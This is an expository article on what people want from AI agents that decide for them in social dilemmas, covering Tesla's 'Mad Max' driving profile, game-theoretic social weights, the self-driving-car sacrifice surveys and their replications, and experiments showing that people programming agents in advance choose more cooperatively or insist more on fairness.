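# What people want from AI agents that act for them in social dilemmas

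## Social dilemmas and agents that act for someone

A software agent acts for a person when it makes choices the person would otherwise make, such as which lane to drive in, which offer to accept, or how much to pay into a shared pot. Many of these choices affect other people, and sometimes the option that is best for the agent's user is bad for everyone else. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study what people want from their agents in such situations, mostly through surveys and small games played for money.

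Some cars already let the driver make this choice on a touchscreen. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the Model S owner's manual, lists five speed profiles. Sloth, the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. Chill stays in slower lanes, Standard follows the flow of traffic, Hurry goes faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max goes faster still and changes lanes even more often. The car keeps the chosen profile for the next drive. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 can slow down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by switching to a faster profile.

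Someone in a car using Mad Max mode may arrive a few minutes early, but other road users have to deal with its lane changes and face some extra risk. If every car drove this way, probably nobody would save much time and everybody would be less safe, though this is a guess rather than a measured result. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, reported for Reuters that the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information about the mode in October 2025. Some drivers had written on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. The regulator was already reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations involving the driving system as a whole, not Mad Max in particular. The OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, classes the mode as a hazard, meaning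 it could plausibly lead to harm.

In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Some researchers use the term more loosely. In *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), an account of its own experiments, the German research centre RC Trust applies it to any conflict between a person's interests and what would benefit others or the group.

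The principal is the person for whom an agent acts. A delegate is a software agent that makes decisions for a principal, and delegation is the handing over of those decisions. In direct play, people make each choice themselves as it comes up. The word "principal" comes from an older literature on employers, managers and other people who act through someone else. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues) applies it to people who instruct machines. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes the older literature's main worry, which is that the agent's goals may diverge from the principal's and that the two may differ in what they know and what they risk. The Mad Max case raises a different worry, that the delegate may do exactly what its principal asked and harm people who had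 no part in the arrangement.

People can delegate decisions and still keep control. In the experiments RC Trust describes, participants wrote rules for simple agents, set goals for others, chose the training data for a third kind, or wrote prompts for language models. The researchers compared people who decided for themselves, people who had to delegate and people who could choose whether to delegate.

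### The helping game

Two people meet once. Each can help the other or refuse, and neither knows what the other will do. A person who helps loses 1 and gives the other person 3. Each cell lists the first person's payoff, then the second person's.

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The first person helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| The first person refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other person helps, the first person gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the other person refuses, the first person gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing is better by 1 in both cases, because helping costs the first person 1 and doesn't affect whether the other person helps. The other person can reason the same way, so if both look after only themselves, they get 0 each when they could have had 2 each by helping.

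The helping game is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the conflict. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) labels the four payoffs T for refusing when the other player cooperates, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual refusal and S for cooperating alone, and requires that T > R > P > S. Here they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The paper also requires that 2R > T + S (here, 4 > 2), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every time. Mutual refusal is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

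### A weight on other people's payoffs

Not everyone looks only after themselves, and a designer can build a delegate that does not. The simplest way to write this down, and the one Hashidate uses for human players, is to suppose that a player maximises

own payoff + α × other's payoff.

The number α is the social weight. For a delegate, "own" means its principal's payoff. Helping changes that payoff by −1 and the other's by +3, so it changes the sum by 3α − 1. The delegate therefore helps exactly when α is at least 1/3. (At exactly 1/3 it is indifferent, and the convention here is that it helps.) When α = 1/2, helping scores 2 + 1 = 3 against a helper, and refusing scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Against a refuser, helping scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and refusing scores 0. Helping scores half a point more in both cases, so the delegate need not predict what the other will do.

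At α = 0, the delegate pursues individual return, so it counts only its principal's gain and refuses to help. At α = 1, it pursues collective welfare, so it counts a stranger's gain as much as its principal's and helps whenever the benefit is larger than the cost. A designer chooses a value of α even without thinking about it, since an objective that leaves other people out has α = 0. Delegates with α = 0.4 and α = 1 behave identically in the helping game but not elsewhere. If helping cost 2 and still gave 3, the threshold would be 2/3, and the delegate with α = 0.4 would refuse.

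Choosing the weight is a social dilemma too. Two principals whose delegates both have α = 1 get 2 each. If one of them switches to α = 0, that principal gets 3 and the other gets −1, and if both switch they get 0. These are the same payoffs as in the helping game, so a principal who cares only about their own return, and who sets the weight without regard to anyone else's setting, should pick 0. Delegation by itself therefore only moves the conflict from choosing whether to help to choosing α. It could do more if a delegate could verify the other delegate's setting and make its help conditional on it, but a fixed α doesn't allow this.

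Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, calculate the threshold differently. They find the smallest share of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium. For a prisoner's dilemma with n players, cost c and benefit b, this share is c/(b(n − 1) − c). For the helping game, it is 1/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, adding half of it gives the player's own payoff a weight of 3/2 and the other player's a weight of 1/2. The ratio of the other player's weight to the player's own is 1/3, so the two methods agree.

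Apt and Schäfer's formula also covers larger groups. If one act of help gave 3 to each of ten other people, a weight of 1/30 on each of them would be enough. In a public goods game, where the group multiplies all contributions by a fixed factor and divides the result evenly, the required weight instead rises with group size, because each member's share of any one contribution shrinks. For some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons (in which users draw on a shared resource), they find that no finite share is enough, which means that any weight α below 1 falls at least slightly short.

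This analysis assumes that someone has put both people's payoffs on one scale. The units are given in the helping game, but in the car example, a designer would have to decide how many of the driver's minutes equal a small added risk to a cyclist before α had any meaning. The choice of scale also changes the threshold. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses logarithms of payoffs, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when (1 + α) log R ≥ log T + α log S. The figure of 1/3 does not apply to that model, which cannot represent the helping game with its current payoffs because −1 has no real logarithm.

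### The other games

Experimenters use a handful of simple games, and their results make little sense without knowing which game people played.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does. Both nevertheless prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but one who goes alone catches nothing, while a hare is a safe, smaller catch. Each should cooperate if, and only if, they are confident enough that the other will.
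- In the snowdrift game, also called chicken, two drivers are stuck behind the same snow and each would like the other to shovel. Shovelling alone still beats staying stuck, so the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.
- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between themselves and a recipient who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero.

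The definitions of the last two follow Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. Other games involve larger groups. In the collective-risk dilemma, for example, group members must jointly contribute a target sum or risk losing what they have kept.

Of the five games, only the prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in the strict sense. It combines two reasons to defect, which researchers call greed (the extra T − R from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (the loss P − S from cooperating alone). In the helping game, both equal 1. The snowdrift game has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear. In its first results, RC Trust reports that delegating raised generosity in the dictator game and lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

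The social weight also has less effect outside the helping game. Suppose a hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A delegate with α = 1 that expects the other hunter to hunt hare scores 0 + 3 by going for the stag and 3 + 3 by hunting hare. It hunts hare, and no larger α would change that, because the other hunter gets 3 either way. To go for the stag, the delegate would need a reason to expect the other hunter to join it.

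In the dictator game the weight fails in another way. Every pound given away takes 1 from the sum and adds α, so a delegate with α below 1 keeps everything and one with α above 1 gives everything away. Yet Niszczota and Antoniou note that people most often regard an equal split as appropriate. They describe such behaviour with a formula in which people lose satisfaction in proportion to the square of how far they fall short of a norm. Someone dividing £10 under a norm of giving £5, with a sensitivity of 0.2, would give £2.50. Responders who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game are just as hard to fit, because rejecting takes money from both players and no α of zero or more could make that the better choice. So α is useful for asking how much others should count, but it is a poor measure of fairness in the sense of equal shares or of punishing people who are unfair.

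### Four things "want" can mean

"What people want" from an agent that acts for them can mean the agent they would choose for themselves, the agent they want others to have, the rule they would accept as law, or what they do when they play a social dilemma.

In the helping game, a person who cares only about their own payoff gives different answers to these questions without being inconsistent. For themselves they choose a delegate that refuses, since it earns 1 more whatever the other delegate does. They want other people's delegates to help, because each one that does brings them 3. They vote for a law that makes every delegate help, their own included, because it gives them 2 instead of 0. When they play the game themselves, they refuse. Someone with α = 1 favours helping in all four cases. So in this game, a survey about other people's agents or about regulation cannot separate the selfish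 from the generous, but people's choice of their own delegate and their choices in play can, provided the choice costs them something.

The experiments measure different members of this set. Surveys on self-driving cars asked about the first two, and people agreed that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives but were unwilling to own one that would. Drivers who select Mad Max show something about the agent they want for themselves, but their choice is weak evidence about the rule for everyone, which is what the regulator has to deal with.

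Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of splitting £10, made either by a person or by a language model acting for a person. Participants were paid a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, and none of them gave up any of the £10. The ratings measure what participants believed others approve of, which is closest to the second meaning.

Games in which people program an agent and then earn what it earns fall between the first meaning and the fourth. Participants choose an agent to act for them and have money at stake, but they choose before any particular encounter. Even in these games, behaviour and stated preference can differ. In the collective-risk experiments that Han and colleagues review, groups that acted through agents reached their target more often, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves.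 Han and colleagues suspect that the unequal earnings within those groups had put people off using agents.

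## The car people would buy and the car they want others to have

The best-known evidence that people want one agent for themselves and another for everyone else comes from surveys about self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked Americans to imagine a car that cannot stop in time and must either stay on course and kill the pedestrians ahead or swerve and kill its own passenger. A casualty-minimising car, which the studies call "utilitarian", minimises deaths even if that means killing its owner. A self-protective car saves its passengers at all costs.

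### The six surveys of 2015

The researchers ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each 25 cents. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed an easy question about the scene, which typically removed a tenth of the sample.

In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants said that sacrificing one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. The researchers also asked for the most moral way to program such a car, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85, but the median guess at how manufacturers would program the cars was 70, so participants expected cars to protect passengers more than they thought was moral.

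The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives at stake until it matched the level in the first survey. So most participants were judging by the number of lives saved and did not think that a pedestrian's life counts for more than a passenger's.

The third survey (259 people) was the first to cover purchases. Participants imagined riding alone, with a coworker or with a family member. Those who imagined a family member aboard still rated the sacrifice as moral, though less strongly (the 95% confidence interval for the mean was 54 to 66 out of 100). But their median likelihood of buying the casualty-minimising car was 19, compared with 50 for the self-protective one. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021),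 which revisits the same results, reports, however, that people who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred to buy the casualty-minimising car. It also notes that most cars on the road carry only their driver.

In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car, once by how moral each was, once by how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and once by how likely they were to buy it. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own. This is the most direct comparison in the six surveys between the agent people want for themselves and the agent they want others to have. Still, 33 points is not a rejection. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2017), a commentary on the surveys,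 describes three options: a car that minimises casualties, one that protects its passenger and one that picks at random. If those were the only options, someone with no preference would give each about 33 points.

The last two surveys dealt with the law. In the fifth (376 people), participants gave the sacrifice a median morality rating of 70, whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing for the law to require it of algorithms than of people, but average support stayed below the midpoint in every version. Support was highest when an algorithm would save ten lives, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that this gap reflected public opinion on a very new issue and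 might not last.

### Whether this is a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern "the classic signature of a social dilemma", and simple arithmetic shows why it could be one. Suppose every emergency involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, everyone owns a car, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions. If p is a person's yearly chance of being the passenger, their chance of being one of the pedestrians is 10p. Their own car affects only their risk as a passenger, if we ignore cases in which it hits its owner. Each cell gives the person's yearly risk of dying.

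| | Other cars minimise casualties | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises casualties | p | 11p |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0 | 10p |

The self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by p, whatever cars other people own. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 10p, instead of the p it would be if everyone bought the casualty-minimising car. This is the helping game with a larger benefit, since sacrificing one life saves ten. A buyer would need to give each stranger a social weight α of only 1/10 to choose the casualty-minimising car.

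The surveys do not establish that people see their situation this way. Slider ratings such as 19 or 50 are not payoffs, and participants did not have to say how their own purchase would depend on what other people bought. A social dilemma also requires that people prefer a world where every car minimises casualties to one where every car protects its passengers. The questions about regulation came closest to testing this preference, and on average participants opposed regulation. Their opposition is odd if the table is right, because regulation would cut even a selfish person's risk by 9p.

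They may have had other reasons. Some people dislike a government forcing them to do things they would otherwise approve of. Others may drive everywhere and hardly ever walk. If their risk as a pedestrian is below p, they are safer when all cars protect passengers, so they face no dilemma. The table also leaves out a third choice, keeping an ordinary car.

Martin and colleagues attribute these answers to how the questions were posed. Some scenarios placed respondents only inside the car, so they may have overlooked that a car buyer is also a pedestrian. Martin and colleagues proposed asking people to imagine both positions, but reported no data. Their objection could explain why people opposed the rule, but it explains the purchase answers less well, because a selfish person who understands both positions would still buy the self-protective car.

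### Japan, Britain and China

*Causes of Social Dilemma* (Morita and Managi, 2019) repeated the third survey in Japan with 14,829 people who had at least some intention of buying a self-driving car. Their mean likelihood of buying was 41.9 for the self-protective car and 38.8 for the casualty-minimising one. About 37% rated the self-protective car higher and 32% the casualty-minimising one. The rest rated the two equally, including 17% who gave both a zero.

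Their data also show how many individuals had purchase intentions that contradicted their moral judgements, which medians cannot show. About 17% of the sample (2,489 people) rated the sacrifice as the more moral action but leaned towards buying the self-protective car. A larger group of 3,952 people rated the sacrifice as more moral and leaned towards the car that would make that sacrifice. Another 2,300 thought it more moral to stay on course and wanted a car that would do so. So the gap exists in Japan, but most people's purchase intentions did not contradict their morals.

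In Morita and Managi's model, people who believed self-driving cars would greatly reduce accidents leaned further towards self-protection than people who believed the cars would greatly increase them. On a scale where 50 means no preference between the cars, the model predicts 43.1 for the first group and 49.8 for the second, even though it predicts a higher morality rating for the first group (55.5, against 50.7). Perhaps the people who trusted the technology took the program more seriously because they believed the car would carry it out. The result casts doubt on the hope that safer cars will make the problem go away. Bonnefon's team had suggested in 2017 that carmakers stress how much self-driving cars reduce a passenger's overall risk, but this result is a correlation and does not show what such a campaign would do.

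*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller gap. The 186 participants in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan chose among three cars: one that saves the most people, one that saves its occupants and one that saves pedestrians. In the UK, 55% said that all cars should save the most people and 46% would buy that car, while only 23% would buy the one that saves its occupants. In Japan, the car that saves pedestrians was the most common answer to both questions, at 55% for all cars and 57% for the car they would buy.

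Participants' answers changed when they were asked to imagine a young relative. When the relative would often ride in the car, 57% of British participants chose the car that saves occupants. When the relative would often be out walking, 50% chose the car that saves pedestrians. In Japan, the figures were 40% and 74%. This supports part of what Martin and colleagues suspected, since what people say they would buy depends heavily on whom they picture and whether that person is riding or walking.

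Takaguchi and colleagues also had participants choose between pairs of cars at different prices. On average, British participants would have wanted a discount of £3,170 to take the self-protective car instead of the casualty-minimising one, and Japanese participants would have wanted £6,470. This is the opposite of what the 2016 paper would suggest. No money changed hands, so the results still only measure stated intentions.

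In Liu's *Public Responses to Selfish and Utilitarian Self-Driving Vehicles*, 580 people in China reported a greater intention to use the self-protective car than the utilitarian one. But they judged the two cars' decisions equally righteous, so they had no moral preference for the utilitarian car that would conflict with this intention.

### Changing seats, and changing the odds

Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested the effect of perspective directly in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. In four experiments in Germany, with 325, 365, 312 and 388 participants, they assigned each person the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants had 15 seconds per scene to say whom the car should sacrifice. In the first two experiments, the choice was between one passenger and one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In the other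 two, it was between one pedestrian and up to ten passengers.

People favored their own safety, with those cast as pedestrians the most willing to sacrifice the passenger and those cast as passengers the least. But the number of people at risk also mattered. In the second experiment, even most of those cast as passengers said the car should sacrifice them to save two or more people. In the third, with the numbers reversed, those cast as pedestrians supported sacrificing the pedestrian once enough passengers were at risk.

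When one life was at stake on each side, most of the German participants chose to sacrifice the passenger, although a majority of those cast as passengers in the fourth experiment did not. In the American survey, only 23% approved of such a sacrifice. The difference may have little to do with nationality, because the Germans had to choose between two deaths, whereas the Americans said whether they approved of a sacrifice. Mayer and colleagues also mention that a German government ethics commission had ruled out sacrificing people who do not create the traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who do.

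A fifth experiment checked whether people were only trying to look good. Participants read a sensitive statement alongside an unrelated one, such as one about their month of birth, and said only whether their answers to the two were the same. This hid each person's view but let the researchers estimate the group's. They found no sign that participants had exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves. These experiments asked how the car should act, not which car people would buy, so they show that self-interest affects moral judgements too.

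A car's choice would also rarely make someone's death certain. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) instead used a stated chance of serious injury. American participants programmed a car to hit either a wall or five pedestrians. They supposedly did this alongside three other owners, whose choices actually came from a computer script.

In the first experiment (94 people), driver and pedestrians faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants chose the wall less often as the risk grew. A fixed social weight cannot explain this, because five pedestrians at 90% stand in the same proportion to one driver at 90% as they do at 10%. The second (276 people) varied the two risks separately, and participants responded to both. In the third (111 people), participants could state how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before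 the car should turn into the wall. The average threshold was always lower than the driver's own risk. For a driver with risk r who switches when the pedestrians' risk is t, the implied weight on each pedestrian is r/(5t), so a threshold below r means a weight above 1/5. (This describes the average, which includes people who always chose the wall or always chose the pedestrians.)

The fourth experiment (200 people) bears most on the social dilemma. The driver's risk was always 90%. The researchers told some participants that between 55% and 85% of earlier participants had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and told others that only 5% to 35% had. People chose the wall more often when they believed that others did, but many in the second group still chose it. De Melo and colleagues did not find the outcome other writers had predicted, in which owners left to choose would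 all end up with self-protective cars.

In the table of risks above, a selfish person should buy the same car whatever other people drive. But these participants did take other drivers into account, so some people who refuse to buy a casualty-minimising car on their own might accept one if they knew others had it too. A law could give them that assurance, but the experiment did not test one. It also attached no payoffs to the choices, so calling it a four-person prisoner's dilemma is the researchers' interpretation.

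### When a rule could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues argue that requiring casualty-minimising cars could backfire, even if everyone would be safer with them and few people will buy them otherwise. Self-driving cars might prevent many ordinary accidents, and a rule that puts buyers off would leave more people driving themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the "utility paradox".

Suppose the rule raises the lives saved per car by a fraction u and lowers the number of cars sold by a fraction d. Total lives saved are then multiplied by (1 + u)(1 − d). The rule reduces the total if this factor is less than 1, which happens when d is greater than u/(1 + u).

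Suppose a fleet of ordinary cars kills 100 people a year. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a forecast that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. If deaths also fell by 90%, replacing the whole fleet would save 90 people and leave 10 deaths. If the rule prevented one of those ten, u would be 1/90, and the rule would backfire if it put off more than about 1.1% of buyers. Even if it prevented all ten, which no rule about emergencies could do, the limit would rise only to 10%, because cars that are already this safe leave few deaths for the rule to prevent.

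The surveys suggest much larger drops than that. The next table treats stated intentions as if they were sales and gives the u a rule would need to break even.

| Survey | Without a rule | With a rule | d | Break-even u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, median likelihood (Bonnefon and colleagues) | 59 | 21 | 64% | 181% |
| United Kingdom, share likely to buy (Takaguchi and colleagues) | 74% | 47% | 36% | 57% |
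| Japan, share likely to buy (Takaguchi and colleagues) | 82% | 60% | 27% | 37% |

The British figure is for a rule that cars must save their occupants, and the Japanese figure is for a rule that they must save pedestrians. Under a casualty-minimising rule, the mean likelihood of purchase was about the same in the UK and lower in Japan. If the 90% forecast is right, u can't exceed 11%, and the rule would lead to more deaths in all three countries.

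But hardly any of the inputs are known. The 90% is a forecast. None of these studies measured how often a car would face such a choice, so u could be close to zero. It would be smaller still if many buyers picked the casualty-minimising car anyway, as 46% of the British participants said they would. The estimate of d comes from people imagining a purchase, and Takaguchi and colleagues noted in 2022 that fully driverless cars were not yet on sale. Even the starting level of demand is uncertain. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, estimated that Japanese consumers would pay too little for the technology to win a meaningful share of the market. The formula uses only the proportional drop in demand, but if few people buy at all, that drop depends on a small group of early buyers, who may not resemble a survey sample.

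Bonnefon and colleagues worry about a delay, which would be temporary. If a rule delayed every purchase by two years over a thirty-year period, d for the whole period would be about 7%, and a u slightly above 7% would make up for it. That is a far easier test than those in the table, though still hard to meet if the cars are already very safe.

To soften the trade-off, Takaguchi and colleagues favour letting buyers choose among settings, at least at first. They mention the option of imposing a casualty-minimising rule once ordinary cars have mostly gone, when refusing a self-driving car would no longer mean driving a more dangerous one. They also suggest subsidies, and estimate that about £4,000 per car might shift Japanese buyers to the casualty-minimising setting.

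### Opting out

*The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2020) applies the same reasoning beyond cars. Even if ethicists agreed on the best principles for a machine, those principles would do no good if people disliked them enough to stop using the machine. They call this the ethical opt-out. People opt out of self-driving cars by not buying them and out of organ donation by not registering as donors. Americans who dislike sentencing algorithms can vote for judges who promise not to use them.

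Kidney exchanges use algorithms to match patients with other patients' willing donors, and these algorithms can weigh the same factors very differently. Before 2016, one American programme gave a patient slightly more priority for being at the same centre as the donor than for being 17 years old. Another gave four times as much priority for being 17 as for being at the same centre. A potential donor could reasonably object to either. Bonnefon and colleagues take no position on whether designers should adapt machines to such objections or try to talk people out of them, but say that both require knowing what people will accept.

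The surveys themselves might scare people off self-driving cars. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this with 369 Americans, half of whom read three crash dilemmas before giving their views on the cars and half afterwards. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them first made no discernible difference to how safe people thought the cars were or how likely they were to buy one. The British and Japanese surveys have a related weakness, because participants first gave their likelihood of buying and only later read about crashes and rules. Given the American result, the drop in their likelihood of buying is probably not just a reaction to hearing about crashes.

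In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) found that people judged the same action in an accident as harder to justify when a self-driving car took it than when a human driver did. This held whether the action killed the pedestrians or the person in the car, so after a real crash a manufacturer could face the harsher judgement whichever rule it had chosen.

The opt-out argument gives a lot of weight to people who can refuse a car, but pedestrians cannot refuse the cars other people buy. If manufacturers adjust their cars until customers stop objecting, they will hear mainly from passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues compare this problem to bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Software could do the same harm without being visible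 on the car. They imagine one car model whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose accidents kill seven. No single crash would reveal the difference, but a regulator with enough accident records could find it.

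## Why people choose more cooperatively when they program an agent in advance

Small conflicts between a driver's comfort and other people's interests come up on ordinary trips, whereas most drivers will probably never face the crashes that surveys ask people to imagine. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied one of these everyday conflicts in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. In five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, people who programmed their cars chose more cooperatively than people who drove.

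In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), a press release, Gratch said the team had expected the opposite. Research on human intermediaries had suggested that acting through a machine might make people more selfish. (By then, though, the team's own experiments with simpler games had already pointed the other way.)

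### The air conditioner experiments

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans recruited online each played a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. In each of ten rounds, their car had stopped and they decided whether to turn on the air conditioning, which would make them more comfortable but use energy. All four players chose at the same time and could not talk to each other. Half the participants decided in the moment, and the other half programmed the car in advance.

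Some made-up numbers show why this is a social dilemma. Suppose air conditioning is worth 4 to the driver who uses it, and each car that runs it lowers the payoff of each of the four drivers by 2. A driver who turns it on gains 4 − 2 = 2, whatever the others do. But if all four turn it on, each ends up with 4 − 8 = −4, compared with 0 if nobody does. Turning it on also lowers the other three drivers' payoffs by 6 in total, so a driver with social weight α leaves it off if 6α is at least 2. This requires an α of at least 1/3, the same threshold as in the helping game.

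Participants who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off more often, by a statistically significant margin. With about 48 people in each group, a difference must be at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be significant, so it was not tiny in this sample. Significant results from small samples tend to overstate the true difference, but the later experiments were larger and found the effect again. The effect did not depend on how selfish or selfless participants had rated themselves.

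In *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, Carne summarises the other four experiments. In the second, the researchers found that selfish short-term rewards stood out less to people who programmed an agent in advance, and concluded that this made them more cooperative.

In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their cars during the game, and they still cooperated more than people who drove the cars themselves. This counts against the possibility that programmed cars look more cooperative only because their programs are fixed. Over ten rounds, a driver who sees the other three running their air conditioning may give up and do the same, while a program that nobody can change carries on as before, even if its owner is no more cooperative than the driver. The result also counts against commitment as an explanation, although *Delegation to artificial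 agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* suggests that agents can work as commitment devices in a different game.

In the fourth experiment, participants adjusted their programs to how the other players had behaved. Pacific Standard reports that programming had an effect whether the others were cooperative or competitive. These findings are compatible, because bad experiences could make programmers and drivers equally less cooperative and leave the gap between them unchanged. With the payoffs above, someone with a fixed social weight α would make the same choice whatever the others did, so these participants were either reciprocating or learning what was normal in the group.

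The effect also appeared in the fifth experiment, which replaced the car story with an abstract social dilemma. In the car story, some people may leave the air conditioning off because saving energy has a good reputation, and they might care more about that reputation when they write a rule than when they are hot. The abstract game does not involve saving energy, so it gives people no such reason to cooperate.

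### Fairer offers and more refusals

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, had earlier compared the two ways of choosing in games about dividing things rather than in social dilemmas. The first three experiments used the ultimatum game and a variant called the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses the money offered, but the proposer still keeps their own share, so the rejection is only symbolic.

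Proposers divided 20 lottery tickets for a $30 prize. The researchers told participants they were playing either another person or an agent acting for another person, but everyone actually played a computer script.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Direct play | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, proposers | 197 | Average offer out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| 2, responders | 198 | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% |
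| 3, responders | 300 | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| 4, sellers | 96 | Negotiations ending in agreement | 44% | 23% |

The first result is the weakest. The difference is less than one ticket in 20, and its p-value of 0.043 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reports nearly the same averages from 194 people playing the same games for the same prize. It is probably an earlier analysis of the same data, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

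A bigger offer in the ultimatum game can also be selfish, because responders are less likely to reject it. The scripted responder accepted every offer of 10 or more tickets, accepted 8 or 9 three times in four, accepted 4 to 7 one time in four and rejected anything lower. Against this script, a proposer who offered 8 would keep 12 × 0.75 = 9 tickets on average, and one who offered 10 would keep 10. Participants didn't know the script, but those who programmed an agent may have thought harder about the danger of rejection. Proposers in the impunity game don't face that danger. They offered less than proposers in the ultimatum game, but the 2016 analysis found no significant difference between the two games in how much programming raised offers. So strategy is unlikely to fully explain why people offered more when they programmed an agent.

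In the second experiment, the participants were responders and received scripted offers of only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. People who programmed an agent marked which offers on a list it should accept. They rejected the unfair offers much more often than people who responded to a single offer. The team had predicted this in 2016, writing that acting through an agent should make people fairer rather than more generous. A more generous responder would accept more low offers, because rejecting them hurts the proposer.

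Insisting on fairness can also leave the group worse off. A responder who rejects 2 tickets in the ultimatum game destroys all 20. In the impunity game, rejection destroys only the responder's 2 tickets and makes the final split less equal, 18 to 0 instead of 18 to 2. Programming did not make these responders kinder, so it led to better outcomes for the group in the air conditioner game but worse ones when the other side was stingy.

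The fourth experiment is harder to interpret as evidence of fairness. Participants sold mobile phones and negotiated the price, the warranty and the length of the financing contract. The best possible deal was worth 760 points to them, but the scripted buyer opened with an offer worth 30 and barely improved it. To program an agent, participants responded to three example offers for each of seven rounds, and the researchers told them that machine learning would extrapolate from their answers. Participants who programmed an agent reached fewer agreements and conceded less than those who negotiated directly. In the last round they still demanded 484 points on average, compared with 307 for direct negotiators.

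De Melo and colleagues interpret this as firmness towards an unfair partner. But participants did not know what any deal was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't tell whether 484 points (64% of the seller's maximum) or 307 points (40%) was the fair demand. The result fits greed, or a wish to bargain hard, about as well as it fits a concern for fairness.

### Why deciding ahead might change the choice

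In direct play, a person has one offer in front of them and money to gain by taking it, while someone who programs an agent must decide what it should do in situations that haven't happened yet. De Melo and colleagues argued in 2018 that people then look for a consistent rule for all these situations, and that a social norm such as an equal split is the obvious choice. According to a 2019 explanation, the reward in any single case also becomes less vivid.

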